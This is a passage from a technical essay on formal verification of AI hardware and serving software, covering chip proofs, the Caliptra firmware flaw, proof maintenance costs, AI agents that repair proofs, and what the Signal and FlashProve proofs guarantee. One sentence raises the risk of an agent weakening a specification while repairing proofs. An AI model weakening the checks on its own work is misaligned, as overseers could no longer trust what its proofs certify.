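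Control logic, by contrast, is hard to verify because a bug may take many clock ticks to appear. A model checker often explores a design only for a fixed number of ticks after a reset, which gives a bounded proof. Suppose the queue above had 1,024 entries and its full signal never worked. Overflowing it would take 1,025 pushes, so a bounded proof of 100 ticks would miss the bug. An engineer can get a complete proof by finding a suitable invariant or by replacing part of the design with a simpler model.

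The networks that carry data between the cores of an AI chip are particularly hard to verify, because packets can block one another in many ways. Axiomise sells a tool that it says can produce complete proofs for such networks within a few hours. It has used the tool on FlooNoC, an open-source network, in a configuration with 288 RISC-V cores. Proprietary networks may be harder to verify.

### How AMD split a proof that was too big

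Wang and Zhu worked at AMD, and their study, which carries a 2017 copyright date, shows how engineers get past the arithmetic limit. AMD had added deep-learning instructions to a GPU. Each packs several multiplications and additions into one step. Wang and Zhu illustrate this with an invented instruction,

```
result = A1*B1 + A2*B2 + C
```

where the A and B values have 16 bits and C has 32, for 96 input bits in total. Simulating the real instructions took several hours each and covered very little. The team couldn't even write a reasonable test plan, because every special value of one input could combine with every special value of the others.

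They instead set out to prove that the RTL gives the same result as a reference model in C. The commercial tool couldn't do this in one step, so they divided the problem in two ways. A case split proves the result separately for different inputs, such as zero and nonzero numbers. Assume-guarantee reasoning first proves an intermediate result, such as the product, then assumes it in the rest of the proof. If effort doubles with every bit, for example, one 96-bit problem takes 2⁹⁶ steps, while two 48-bit problems take 2⁴⁹ in total. At a billion steps a second, that is 2.5 trillion years compared with six and a half days, though real problems don't divide this neatly.

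The proof for the invented instruction needed five levels:

1. Treat infinities and invalid numbers ("not a number") separately. The tool couldn't finish the case with ordinary numbers.
2. For ordinary numbers, prove that the C model and the RTL compute the same products, and assume this from then on. The tool still couldn't prove the final result.
3. Prove that the sums agree, then use that to prove the final result. The tool managed the last step but couldn't prove that the sums agree.
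4. Split the proof about the sums into cases. The C model converts each 16-bit number to 32 bits before multiplying, so its exponents differ from those in the RTL. The difference can take only a limited number of values, which gave 22 proofs, and the tool completed 21.
5. Split the remaining proof by which of the added numbers has the largest exponent. The tool completed every case.

A separate proof shows that the smaller results together imply the original one, so a badly chosen split can waste time but can't leave a gap in the proof.

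Sometimes the C model and the RTL shared no intermediate results. The C code might multiply two 32-bit numbers directly, while the RTL multiplies their 16-bit halves and combines the four products later. In those cases, Wang and Zhu rewrote the C code to use the same halves. The method works like long multiplication, where 23 × 45 is 3 × 5, plus ten times (3 × 4 + 2 × 5), plus a hundred times 2 × 4, which gives 1,035. Their printed C code adds the four products without scaling them by place value, which would give 45 in the decimal example. This is probably a slip in a simplified example, but it shows why someone also has to prove that the rewritten reference is equal to the original.

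The paper reports verification results for seven real instructions. Verifying the floating-point instruction took 30 threads, the slowest of which ran for 82 minutes. The six fixed-point instructions each took a single thread between 52 seconds and about an hour. Those with eight multiplications took little more than a minute, while those with four took 19 and 61 minutes, perhaps because packing eight pairs into an instruction leaves fewer bits for each number.

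These are only the computer's running times. An engineer who knew the design had to find each split, and Wang and Zhu don't say how long that took. The proofs also cover only the arithmetic unit. They don't show whether the GPU fetches the right numbers, and any mistake in the C model would go undetected.

### A Lean model of AWS Trainium

Amazon is building the kind of formal chip model that proofs about compilers and kernels need. It covers Trainium, the AI chip that Anthropic and other companies use. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier for the Trainium AI* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean, made up of four parts:

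- an assembler, which turns readable instructions into the chip's binary format
- a formal definition of what the chip's compute engines do
- a simulator and debugger, which runs Trainium programs according to that definition
- a short chain of intermediate languages for translating structured programs into instructions

The team generates the specifications of hundreds of instructions from the hardware team's own source. This avoids a common problem, in which someone copies specifications from a manual by hand and they become outdated when the chip changes. Generating the specifications doesn't prove that the silicon follows them, and an error in the hardware team's source would carry over into Lean. AWS engineers can look for such errors by running the same program on the simulator and on a real chip and comparing the results.

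In the long term, the team aims to extend the chain of intermediate languages into a verified compiler like CompCert. It also faces a conflict between definitions that run quickly and those that are convenient in proofs. The team is gradually introducing verification into tools that AWS already uses in production. AI coding assistants help write the specifications and proofs.

### Mangrove, a GPU with a proof

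Most formal work on GPU software assumes that the hardware behaves as its instruction set specifies. *Modular Deductive Verification of a GPU Hardware Implementation* (Lee, 2026) proves that this holds for a small GPU called Mangrove. Lee wrote the design in a hardware language inside the proof assistant Rocq. Mangrove uses the RISC-V instruction set, plus instructions from the open-source GPU Vortex for managing groups of threads.

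The main difficulty is that a fast processor starts new instructions before it has finished old ones. The instruction set describes one instruction at a time, while the hardware may have many in progress. Lee connects the two by working out what would happen if every unfinished instruction ran to completion. Some of these instructions are waiting for a value from memory, so the result is a tree of possible states, with a branch for each value memory might return. Lee then proves that the one-at-a-time specification allows everything in the tree.

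The specification of the core doesn't describe the pipeline or how the memory works, so an engineer could add a cache and keep the proof about the core, as long as the cache behaves like plain memory from the outside. The proof also holds for any number of thread groups and threads per group, as long as both numbers are powers of two greater than one, so an engineer can increase them without proving the design again.

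Lee also proved correct a kernel of 22 instructions that adds two lists of numbers. The combined theorem, which covers the system from the assembly code down to the hardware, guarantees that if the host computer sets up the memory correctly and launches the kernel, it will read back the right sums. The conditions include no overlap between the output and the inputs, and a limit of 2³² on the list length plus the number of threads, so that an index can't wrap round.

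On an FPGA, Mangrove ran at 125 megahertz, about half the clock speed of Vortex. On a program dominated by arithmetic, Mangrove completed twice as many instructions per clock cycle, so the two took about the same time. Mangrove was slower at matrix multiplication, which matters more to an AI lab. With eight groups of threads, it needed 2.3 times as many cycles as Vortex and, at half the clock speed, took nearly five times as long. With sixteen groups, it took a little over twice as long. Lee attributes the gap to Mangrove's lack of a data cache rather than to the proof, which seems right because a program limited by memory also performed badly.

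Mangrove shows that a complete proof of a GPU is possible, but a vendor couldn't easily apply the method to an existing chip. Its engineers would first have to translate the chip's RTL into a proof assistant's language, which normally takes substantial manual effort, according to *Rtl2lean* (Lyu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool translates RTL into Lean automatically and generates theorems about the design's modules.

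### The Caliptra flaw

A correct chip can still run the wrong firmware. Many chips therefore contain a root of trust, a small component that checks the firmware before the chip runs it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced a shared open-source design for one, called Caliptra (Larabel, 2022, *AMD, Google, Microsoft & NVIDIA Announce "Caliptra" Open-Source Root of Trust*). Caliptra also signs an attestation, a report of which firmware it has loaded, so that someone can check the machine remotely.

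Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) describes using AI models to look for code that breaks its own implicit rules. One bug found this way was in Caliptra's firmware update process and could have let the root of trust run unverified firmware, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS, Linux* (2026). Faisal's *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (2026) identifies it as CVE-2026-11835, which became public in August.

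The update code read the new firmware from a staging area in memory, verified it, and then copied it into the memory that Caliptra runs from. It should have checked that the staging area was at the address fixed in the chip's configuration, but it accepted any address. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an attacker could choose memory that another processor could write to, then swap the firmware after it was verified but before it was copied. The attestation would still report the verified firmware, so a lab that sends its model weights only to machines with the right attestation would have had no warning.

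To exploit the August flaw, an attacker first needed control of the firmware on a neighboring microcontroller, and the Caliptra project rated the flaw's severity as medium. But OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) records a June flaw that let an update bypass Caliptra's check of that microcontroller's firmware, because the code tested a function's result incorrectly. On a system with both flaws, an attacker might have been able to use the June flaw to gain the control needed for the August one, though there are no reports that anyone did.

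There is no public evidence that anyone had formally verified the faulty update code. NCC Group (2023) carried out a security assessment of Caliptra for Microsoft, including its boot code, but this was three years earlier and on an older version. A proof might have missed the flaw too. A simple specification would be:

```
after the check:   digest(staging area) = signed digest
after the copy:    firmware memory = staging area
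therefore:         digest(firmware memory) = signed digest
```

An ordinary verifier for sequential code would accept this argument, because it assumes that memory changes only when the program writes to it. A useful proof has to assume that other processors can change unprotected memory at any moment. That proof would fail until someone added the missing address check or made the code copy the firmware to private memory before verifying it. The June flaw would have been easier to catch. Trying to prove that new firmware never starts unless the check returned success would have exposed it.

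Anthropic found the August flaw by having an AI agent review the source code, without a formal proof. The company also compared this method with others on 21 known bugs in ordinary software libraries. Given only the source code, agents that reviewed it found 11 of the bugs. Agents that tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct, treating any failed step as a clue, found eight. When the researchers also told the model which rule the code was supposed to follow, review found 20 and informal proofs found all 21. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working out what the code should do, as it does in formal verification. A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 by reviewing the source code alone.

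Caliptra's developers had fixed the flaw by the time Anthropic published its report, but the faulty code is in read-only memory, which the manufacturer normally builds into the chip. The corrected source may therefore not help chips already in use. Even firmware that owners can replace takes time to fix. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix for a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware, could take months to reach machines in use. Boot code is a good target for a proof because it is small and critical, and a fault in it can be nearly as permanent as one in the circuits. NVIDIA trained its engineers in SPARK for this kind of code.

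The hardware beneath the firmware is much larger. Caliptra has more than 300,000 lines of RTL, according to Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells a security analyzer for chip designs. Caspia says its tool identified 10 critical items in this code, but doesn't say in the announcement whether Caliptra's developers have confirmed them.

### AI provers for Verilog

Harmonic announced in October 2026 that its Aristotle agent supports Verilog. The reported trials at NVIDIA and other chipmakers are weak evidence that Aristotle works on production designs, because Inc. Russia's report of the trials gives no results and, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*, NVIDIA's venture capital arm has invested in Harmonic.

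An AI agent could be useful well before it can verify a whole chip. In AMD's method, a person had to find every split, and the tool did the rest. An agent could propose many splits and try them overnight, and the final check would catch any that left out a case. It could also suggest invariants that turn a bounded proof into a complete one. As with software, people would have to check any assumptions the agent added about a circuit's inputs.

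Chip engineers already use AI for other parts of verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants report using AI beyond trials, but only 9.0 percent describe it as broadly integrated into their verification work. Siemens counted older machine-learning methods as AI. The most common uses are debugging, writing tests and analyzing what the tests cover. The main obstacles are fitting AI into existing tools, the availability and quality of data, and trust in the results. Cost is not a main obstacle, perhaps because AI costs little compared with a respin.

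### How chip vendors differ from AI labs

A chip vendor has to find faults before manufacturing, so it can compare the cost of a proof with the cost of a respin. An AI lab can usually roll back faulty serving code, as Anthropic could when its models' answers got worse, so a proof is worth less to it. Labs that design their own chips, such as Google and OpenAI, have the same incentives as a vendor to verify the chip, but their incentives to verify the software that runs on it are those of a software company.

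Chip vendors also employ engineers who work only on verification. In *IC design*, Darbari, who runs a company, Axiomise, that sells help with verification, cites the 2020 Wilson survey for a ratio of five verification engineers to every designer on processor projects. Most of those engineers probably spend their time on simulation, but they are used to writing down what a design should do, and Wang and Zhu report that commercial formal tools no longer require a specialist. Few AI labs have a comparable group for their training or serving code.

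A chip company's engineers can read its RTL, but secrecy keeps them from publishing much about it. Wang and Zhu left out the names of AMD's instructions and used an invented design for their example. Other companies can't check such proofs or build on them, which is one reason so much public work concerns open designs such as Vortex and Caliptra. An AI lab that buys its chips usually has neither the RTL nor a formal definition of the instructions, so it can't verify its software down to the hardware, however many proof engineers it hires. AWS can generate a Lean model of Trainium because it owns the design. Anthropic, which runs its models on Trainium, would need AWS to share that model before it could prove anything about how its own code runs on those chips.

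## Keeping proofs valid while the code changes

A chip design stops changing when it goes to manufacturing, but the software that trains and serves models may change many times a day. A proof covers only one version of the code, so if developers change the code without repairing the proof, the lab has no guarantee about the new version.

### Why proofs break

The most obvious reason a proof stops being valid is a change to the code. The cache manager in the earlier budget relies on the invariant that each block's counter equals the number of requests holding that block. Suppose developers add a feature that moves a paused request's data to ordinary memory so that other requests can use its GPU blocks. The paused request's table still lists the old blocks, so someone has to decide whether the request still "holds" them, restate the invariant and prove that every operation preserves it. Even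 if the new code is short, they have to redo at least six of the 60 cases, one for each of the six operations assumed earlier.

The specification can also change. After proving that seL4's C code met its specification, the team set out to prove that the kernel keeps one program's secrets from another. The original specification left some choices open, and code can leak a secret by using it to make one of those choices. For example, if a specification allows a variable to be either 0 or 1, code that copies a secret bit into the variable still meets the specification. The team therefore had to remove the open choices that programs could observe, then repair the existing proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) puts this work at 18.5 person-months, although the C code needed little change apart from a new scheduler.

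A proof that relies on an SMT solver can fail even when the code and the specification stay the same. The counter invariant applies to every block, so the solver has to choose which blocks to apply it to. It returns "unknown" if it chooses too few and runs out of time if it chooses too many. These choices depend on rules of thumb inside the solver, and *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that renaming a variable can disturb them enough to make a proof fail. It also reports that moving Verus from version 4.12.5 of the solver Z3 to version 4.16.0 broke proofs in Verus's standard library, its tests and six other projects.

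Eight of the 29 practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues complained of such instability. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found it in all three software domains they measured, and it was worse for queries that take longer on average. A team can treat a slow proof as likely to break. Solvers may become more stable. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) traces one common cause to how solvers count the depth of a chain of such choices. Its fix reduced unstable outcomes by 94 percent on the known unstable queries in a standard benchmark.

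All of these failures are visible, but a proof can also keep passing after one of its assumptions has become false. vLLM's builds used to pick up new versions of FlashInfer automatically, so a test could pass on Monday and crash on Wednesday with no relevant change to vLLM. A proof that assumed a contract for a FlashInfer function would have passed on both days, because the verifier doesn't check the function's code against the contract. vLLM now pins the version of every package it tests with. A lab with proofs should do the same and review the assumed contracts at each update.

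### A model of the yearly cost

A rough estimate of maintenance needs three numbers:

```
yearly cost = changes per year * share of proof redone per change * original cost
            = 50 * 2% * $600,000
            = $600,000
```

If the lab makes 50 changes a year and each invalidates 2 percent of the proof, it pays the equivalent of the whole proof again every year. Making proofs cheaper doesn't change the ratio of yearly maintenance cost to original cost. At the same rates, the $86,000 proof of the cache manager would cost another $86,000 a year to maintain, and more if AI agents also lead developers to change the code more often.

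The share redone is the hardest number to estimate. The seL4 team recorded how much work several changes caused, all before AI could help:

| Change to seL4 | Time to design and write | Time to verify again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimization | About 1 day | 2–3 days |
| System call that combines existing ones | 1 day | Less than about a week |
| Single-use permissions for replying to a message | Not reported | About 1 person-year |
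| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

The reply permissions changed less than 5 percent of the code but took 17 percent as much effort as the original proof, because they broke invariants that the whole kernel relied on. A small optimization took about 0.1 percent of the 11 person-years specific to seL4's proof. If 48 of the 50 changes in the example were that small and the other two were as disruptive as the reply permissions, the yearly cost would fall from $600,000 to about $233,000, with the two disruptive changes accounting for almost nine-tenths of that. A lead can therefore learn more about the likely cost by asking which planned features break an invariant than by counting commits.

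Keeping proofs valid as code changes is difficult even for experts. Gerwin Klein (2015) called predicting how much effort it will take to redo a proof "a bit of a black art", and described updating seL4's proofs as "significant work", though manageable. This work is partly offset because the seL4 team no longer has to fix implementation bugs in the verified code, which are a common reason for changing ordinary software.

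Most changes to a library may leave its proofs intact. Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, reports that about 16 of the 616 changes proposed to Amazon's cryptographic library in 2023 (2.6 percent) required proof fixes. Peng describes the effort only as "reasonable". If each of the 16 changes had invalidated 2 percent of the proof, the year's maintenance would have taken about a third as much work as the original proof. The proofs cover only selected algorithms, so many of the 616 changes probably didn't touch verified code.

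### How fast serving code changes

AI serving code changes much faster than that library. Luu (2026) reports in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 commits in June 2026, or 64 a day, a rate similar to PyTorch's. At that pace they would merge about 23,000 a year. The project puts out a release every two weeks.

Some of these changes replace whole components. The September 2026 release, *v0.29.0*, contains 594 commits from 277 contributors. It switched all models by default to a rewritten version of the component that runs them, and kept the old version for a few cases. A proof about the old version would now be of little use to most people who run vLLM.

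Suppose 1 percent of vLLM's yearly commits, or 230 changes, affected a verified cache manager. Maintenance would cost $2.8 million a year if each change invalidated 2 percent of a $600,000 proof, and $138,000 if each invalidated 0.1 percent. No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of a proof that each change invalidates in serving code, so a lab should record it during a trial before committing to a large proof.

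The speed of code changes is also a reason to want proofs. In May 2026, vLLM needed two emergency patches within days of a release. One fault broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model when users split it across several of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and the other greatly slowed a DeepSeek model. Both had passed the project's tests. A check of how the model was split might have caught the first fault. A proof that the results were correct would not have caught the second, because the problem was speed.

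### Verifying only what stays the same

A lab can reduce maintenance by verifying only code that rarely changes, such as the cache's allocator, and only testing the kernels and scheduler. It then has no guarantee about the rest of the program, including whether that code calls the allocator correctly.

The seL4 team also limits what it verifies. It often tries out new features without a proof and keeps some on an experimental branch until they are ready for verification. Someone who wants a verified feature that isn't already planned usually has to pay for it. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* describes how a donation paid for the framework of a proof about a new variant of the kernel, which has roughly 500 C functions. Completing the proof depended on further funding.

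Users of the verified kernel may also have to accept slower code. In 2014 the fastest unverified version of seL4 could pass a message between programs in 188 processor cycles, and the verified version took 227. The team saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster code, but didn't think every small gain justified another proof.

Good structure can keep more of a proof valid when the code changes. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, describe separating processor-specific parts from general ones, so that the team can reuse the general parts on a new chip. They also prove security properties about the abstract specification, which many optimizations don't change. This works less well for features that affect the whole kernel, such as support for several processor cores.

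The seL4 proof has nevertheless lasted. It grew from 200,000 lines to a million, and in 2026, 17 years after the original result, the seL4 Foundation announced a completed proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors.

### Rerunning the proofs on every commit

The proofs for Amazon's s2n library, which implements the protocol that secures web traffic, run in the same automated system as its tests. If a developer's change breaks a proof, the new code can't enter production until someone repairs the code or the proof. Dodds, Launchbury and Magill write in *Formal Methods at Scale* that such proofs need careful initial design but can often run again after a change without human help.

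The s2n specification describes the inputs and outputs of each C function, but not the steps inside it. When developers rewrite the body of a function, the solver can therefore usually find a new proof by itself. If they add an argument, someone has to update the proof script. During one year of development, the s2n proofs needed only three manual updates.

The team's automated proof covers only a sample of message lengths, chosen to reach every branch of the code. Messages can be up to 16,000 bytes long, and checking every length on each commit would take too long. The proof could therefore miss a fault that occurs only at an unchecked length. Amazon's larger cryptographic library now has proofs for messages of any length for many of its verified algorithms, and its whole set of proofs runs in about 30 minutes.

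That would be fast enough for vLLM, whose tests already take one to two hours, but repairs would be the bottleneck. If 2.6 percent of vLLM's commits broke a proof, as in Amazon's library, someone would have to fix between one and two proofs a day. Developers waiting for those repairs would soon want permission to merge without them, and the lab would then have no proof for the latest code.

### Testing the code against a verified model

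AWS took a different approach with Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a short, readable model of the system, written in Lean, and the team proves security properties of that model. The production code is in Rust and has no proof, so the team feeds the same random inputs to the model and the Rust code and checks that the results agree. The team found subtle bugs before release through both the proofs and the tests.

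For a KV cache, the model could keep a plain list of which requests hold each block. A test program would generate random sequences in which requests start, share blocks and finish, then compare the model's free blocks with the real program's. Developers could rewrite the real code every day without changing the proof, as long as the rules stayed the same.

The lab would lose the guarantee that the running code satisfies the theorem. Suppose the Rust program stores each block's counter in 8 bits, while the model uses integers with no maximum. If 256 requests share a block, the real counter can wrap to 0, and the program may free the block while they are all using it. The proof about the model would still be correct, and random tests with at most 20 requests would never find the fault. Sharing on that scale is plausible because many requests to a chatbot begin with the same instructions.

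This approach is probably the best choice for serving code that changes daily. It takes more work than ordinary testing, but engineers no longer have to update the proof after every optimization, and the tests can check results against a precise answer.

### Letting AI agents redo the proof

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a proof that needed maintenance even though the code hadn't changed. Ochem had used SPARK seven years earlier to verify code that copies data between areas of memory, but the proof no longer passed with the latest prover. Ochem knew how to fix it but expected the work to take several days, which was hard to justify for code already known to be correct.

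An AI agent completed the repair in about an hour, with a few high-level hints. It ran the prover, read which checks had failed, adjusted the assertions that guide the proof and tried again. Ochem then asked the agent to make the proof easier for the solver, and it cut the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. If slow queries are less stable, this change should also help the proof survive the next update.

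Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells SPARK. The time saved is an estimate from a single case, and the case was favorable because the code was correct and already contained the specification and much of the reasoning behind the proof. By contrast, an agent repairing a proof after a code change may have to discover that the new code is wrong.

*VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) tested that harder situation with GPT-6 Astra. Another agent wrote 12 updates to six small Python components, with functions of 5 to 17 lines. The model had three attempts at each proof. It succeeded in 14 of 24 trials with the old proofs and in 10 without them. The whole difference came from one package, where the old proof happened to reveal useful facts about a text-matching library. The difference disappeared when the model was given those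 facts in both conditions. The experiment also included changes from real project histories, but the tool couldn't handle any of them.

Repairing a larger piece of code is harder still. In *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark of concurrent Rust programs, agents using GPT-5.6 Luna repaired 56 to 64 of 75 isolated gaps in proofs, but only 5 to 8 of 17 whole modules. Of the tasks that every agent had failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then solved five of the seven isolated ones but only one of the seven whole modules. Stronger models exist and would probably do better, but the difference suggests that coordinating many repairs is a separate difficulty.

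An agent can instead discard the old proof and write a new one. CryptoProver's successful run cost $467. At that price, new proofs for vLLM's releases, which come every two weeks, would cost about $12,000 a year, and new proofs for every commit would cost $10.7 million a year. A lab that proves only its releases would have no guarantee for the code it runs between them, and it would have to delay a release whenever the agent failed.

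One way to guard against an agent weakening the specification is to check its repository changes against written contracts, as in *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026). Sometimes the agent needs more freedom, as in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), where the system repairs a verified compiler and updates its proofs, including after changes to the formal definition of what a program means. A person should review any change to such a definition.

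### Large machine-written proofs

AI agents have only recently begun writing large proofs, so no one has maintained one for as long as seL4's proof. Whether they will be easier or harder to maintain depends on whether people still need to understand them.

A million lines of proof written by an agent would probably be harder to maintain than seL4's proof. Agents in the Vero benchmark tended to work on each specification separately. An agent that works this way may prove the same fact about counters in 40 places, where a human proof engineer would usually write one lemma. A change to the counters can then break all 40 proofs. The repetition also makes every check slower.

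Repetition may not be a problem for an agent. At about a dollar per proof, the figure in the VeriContest report, 40 repairs would cost less than an hour of a proof engineer's time. Reviewers don't need to read the repaired steps either. In *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs*, the old invariant had to be replaced but the final theorem stayed the same, so reviewers could still judge the result by a statement they already knew.

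Machine-written proofs are therefore likely to be cheaper to maintain when the invariants still hold after a change and the repairs are local. When a change breaks an invariant across the whole system, a disorganized machine-written proof could be harder to repair than a human one, since neither people nor agents may be able to tell why the old argument worked. A lab can throw away most of the proof steps after a change, but it should keep the invariants in a short, readable file with the reason for each, because finding them again is what agents do least reliably.

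## Judging what a finished proof guarantees

Once a proof passes on the current version of the code, someone still has to work out what it guarantees. "Formally verified" in an announcement can mean that a program never crashes, that it computes the right answer, or that an idealized version of it does not leak secret data. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know which property was proved, for which inputs, for which build of the program, on what model of the machine and under what assumptions. The reader also needs to know who checked that the specification matches what the program is supposed to do.

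### Google DeepMind's proof about Signal

Google DeepMind's claim to have proved security properties of libsignal is a good one to practice on, because it is large and DeepMind has published the proof. Libsignal is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, on which WhatsApp and Google Messages build their encryption. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the properties with a system of AI agents of the same name, which DeepMind announced on November 10, 2026.

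The work had four parts:

1. Agents wrote a model in Lean of AArch64 (another name for ARM64), including registers, memory, system calls and the behavior of a Linux process.
2. Researchers guided a specification agent that turned Signal's security goals into Lean statements, and human experts reviewed every one.
3. Prover agents worked on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's proof checker passed it against the approved specification.
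4. Agents audited the result and marked about 1 percent of the codebase for people to look at again.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. According to Tom's Hardware, about 1.2 million concern the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million connect that reasoning to individual machine instructions. The summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, puts the total at only "over three million". The roughly 26,000 lines of specification and machine model that the proofs rest on matter more to a reviewer, because Lean can't check whether they describe Signal's goals or the processor correctly.

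A commenter on a blog post about the project, Schneier (2026), *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, asked who is going to read six million lines of Lean. People need to read only the trusted part, which is 26,000 lines. At an assumed 100 lines an hour, that would take one person six and a half weeks of full-time work, compared with about 32 years for the whole proof. It is still a serious job, and it takes someone who knows both cryptography and Lean.

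### What the Signal proof covers

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four main properties. Handshake secrecy means that only the two parties learn the secret they agree on at the start of a session. Authentication means that a message that appears to come from a contact really does. The other two concern stolen keys. In simplified form, each phone holds a chain key and computes

```
message key     =  F(chain key)
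next chain key  =  G(chain key)
```

where nobody can feasibly run F or G backwards. A thief who copies the fifth chain key can compute the sixth and seventh but not the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret if the phone has deleted the old keys. This is forward secrecy. Post-compromise security protects later messages, because the phones keep mixing fresh secrets into the chain and a thief who no longer has access loses track. It doesn't help someone whose phone is still under the thief's control.

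The theorems also differ in the attacker they assume. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a sealed box that only the right key opens, and covers every sequence of steps an attacker could take with such boxes. A computational proof treats messages as bits and limits the probability that an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. The result about a future quantum computer is symbolic and covers only the secrecy of the handshake, so it would be too broad to claim that DeepMind had proved Signal safe against quantum computers.

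The team linked libsignal, its source unmodified, with a small command-line program, called a harness, that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages, and verified the resulting AArch64 binary. An iPhone runs a different binary, from a different build, on a different operating system, although ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes the proof as reaching the exact code running on devices. The proof also excludes group chats and most of the app, so every theorem would remain true if someone added code to the app that copied messages after decryption.

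The assumptions need the most attention. The proof excludes key generation, so it assumes good keys. If a faulty generator could produce only 32,768 different keys, an attacker could try them all almost instantly, and forward secrecy would be worthless in practice. Libnanews' *Signal* notes that contracts and assumptions also stand in for the low-level cryptography. CryptoProver's proof about curve25519-dalek concerns Rust source code, so using it to fill part of this gap would require showing that the Verus contracts imply the Lean ones and that the compiler preserved them.

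The list of properties also doesn't include resistance to an attacker who measures how long the program takes to run. Code can return the right answer and still reveal a key through its timing, so a reviewer who cares about such attacks should ask for a separate result on timing.

The specification's reviewers seem well chosen, and the researchers say they spent most of their effort on specifications rather than proofs. Infobae's *Google DeepMind usó IA para verificar matemáticamente la seguridad del cifrado* (2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged a head start from earlier proofs about smaller parts of Signal's code. Those proofs came from Signal Shot, a public project that Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers launched in April 2026. A lab that verifies its own serving code won't have that head start.

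The final audit is harder to assess, because agents chose what people looked at again. If the 1 percent refers to the Lean code, it comes to 65,000 lines, more than twice the trusted part. A reviewer can rely less on an agent's judgment by having Lean print every axiom that a theorem uses and using a short program to collect every definition that its statement depends on. The result is a complete list of what someone has to read, whether or not an agent found it suspicious.

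### FlashProve

FlashProve has a more complicated gap between the theorem and the program. The prototype, which Anthropic built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model generated a particular reply. An outside evaluator could use it to check that a company is serving the model the evaluator tested.

The word "proof" has two meanings here. For each reply, a program called the prover creates a cryptographic proof, a data file of about 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens, and another program, the verifier, checks it. The Lean proofs are about the protocol that the two programs are supposed to follow. They establish that the verifier accepts an honest prover's file (completeness), that a dishonest prover has only a tiny chance of getting a false claim accepted (soundness), and that the file doesn't reveal anything secret, such as the weights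 (zero-knowledge).

Anthropic released two verifiers, a fast one in C++ and a slow one in Lean. Help Net Security reports that the system exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the code that runs) and that the team doesn't promise that they agree. Someone has to check by hand that they match. The prover has no formal tooling.

How much this matters depends on which part is wrong:

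| Part | Evidence that it is right | What a fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| Lean verifier | A proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers | Little, if the theorem is the intended one |
| C++ verifier | Agreement with the Lean verifier on every test proof | Accept a false claim about which model replied |
| Prover | Ordinary code review | Fail on an honest reply, or leak secret information |

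A bug in the unverified prover can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, because soundness has to hold against every possible prover, including a malicious one. Such a bug matters more to the company that owns the weights, since the secrecy theorem applies only if the company's prover follows the protocol. For the evaluator, the C++ verifier is the greater concern. Testing it on valid files gives little evidence that it rejects forged ones, so the evaluator should run the slow Lean version for an important dispute.

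A mismatch between a paper and its formal version is a realistic concern. Succinct, a cryptography company, used Claude to formalize one of its own papers and found an error in 30 pages of dense mathematics. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the paper called a protocol perfectly zero-knowledge when it was only statistically so, and only if the verifier follows the rules. This means the protocol could leak a negligible amount of information instead of none. The error made no practical difference. Succinct also found the formal statements easier to review once it had lined up each English theorem with its Lean version, and a lab could copy that format with little effort.

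Even a perfect FlashProve file covers only one reply. Proving every reply is impractical because in Anthropic's tests it took about 72 times as much computing per GPU as serving the same model normally, so an evaluator would have to sample. If a company secretly sent 1 percent of requests to a cheaper model, and the evaluator could demand proofs for 300 random past replies, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If the company knew in advance which replies the evaluator would check, the chance could be zero.

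### Weak specifications and impossible assumptions

A correct proof can still be nearly worthless if its theorem states too little. The compression library from the introduction has a theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A compressor that returns its input unchanged also satisfies that theorem, although it saves no space. The theorem also covers only files that the library compressed itself, so the library could still crash on a damaged archive from elsewhere.

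Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make every conclusion provable. Suppose an engineer specifying the slot function remembers that vLLM never allocates block 0 and uses 0 to mark unused places in the table:

```
assume   every entry of table lies between 1 and N-1
assume   unused entries of table are 0
assume   table has at least one unused entry
ensure   slot = 7
```

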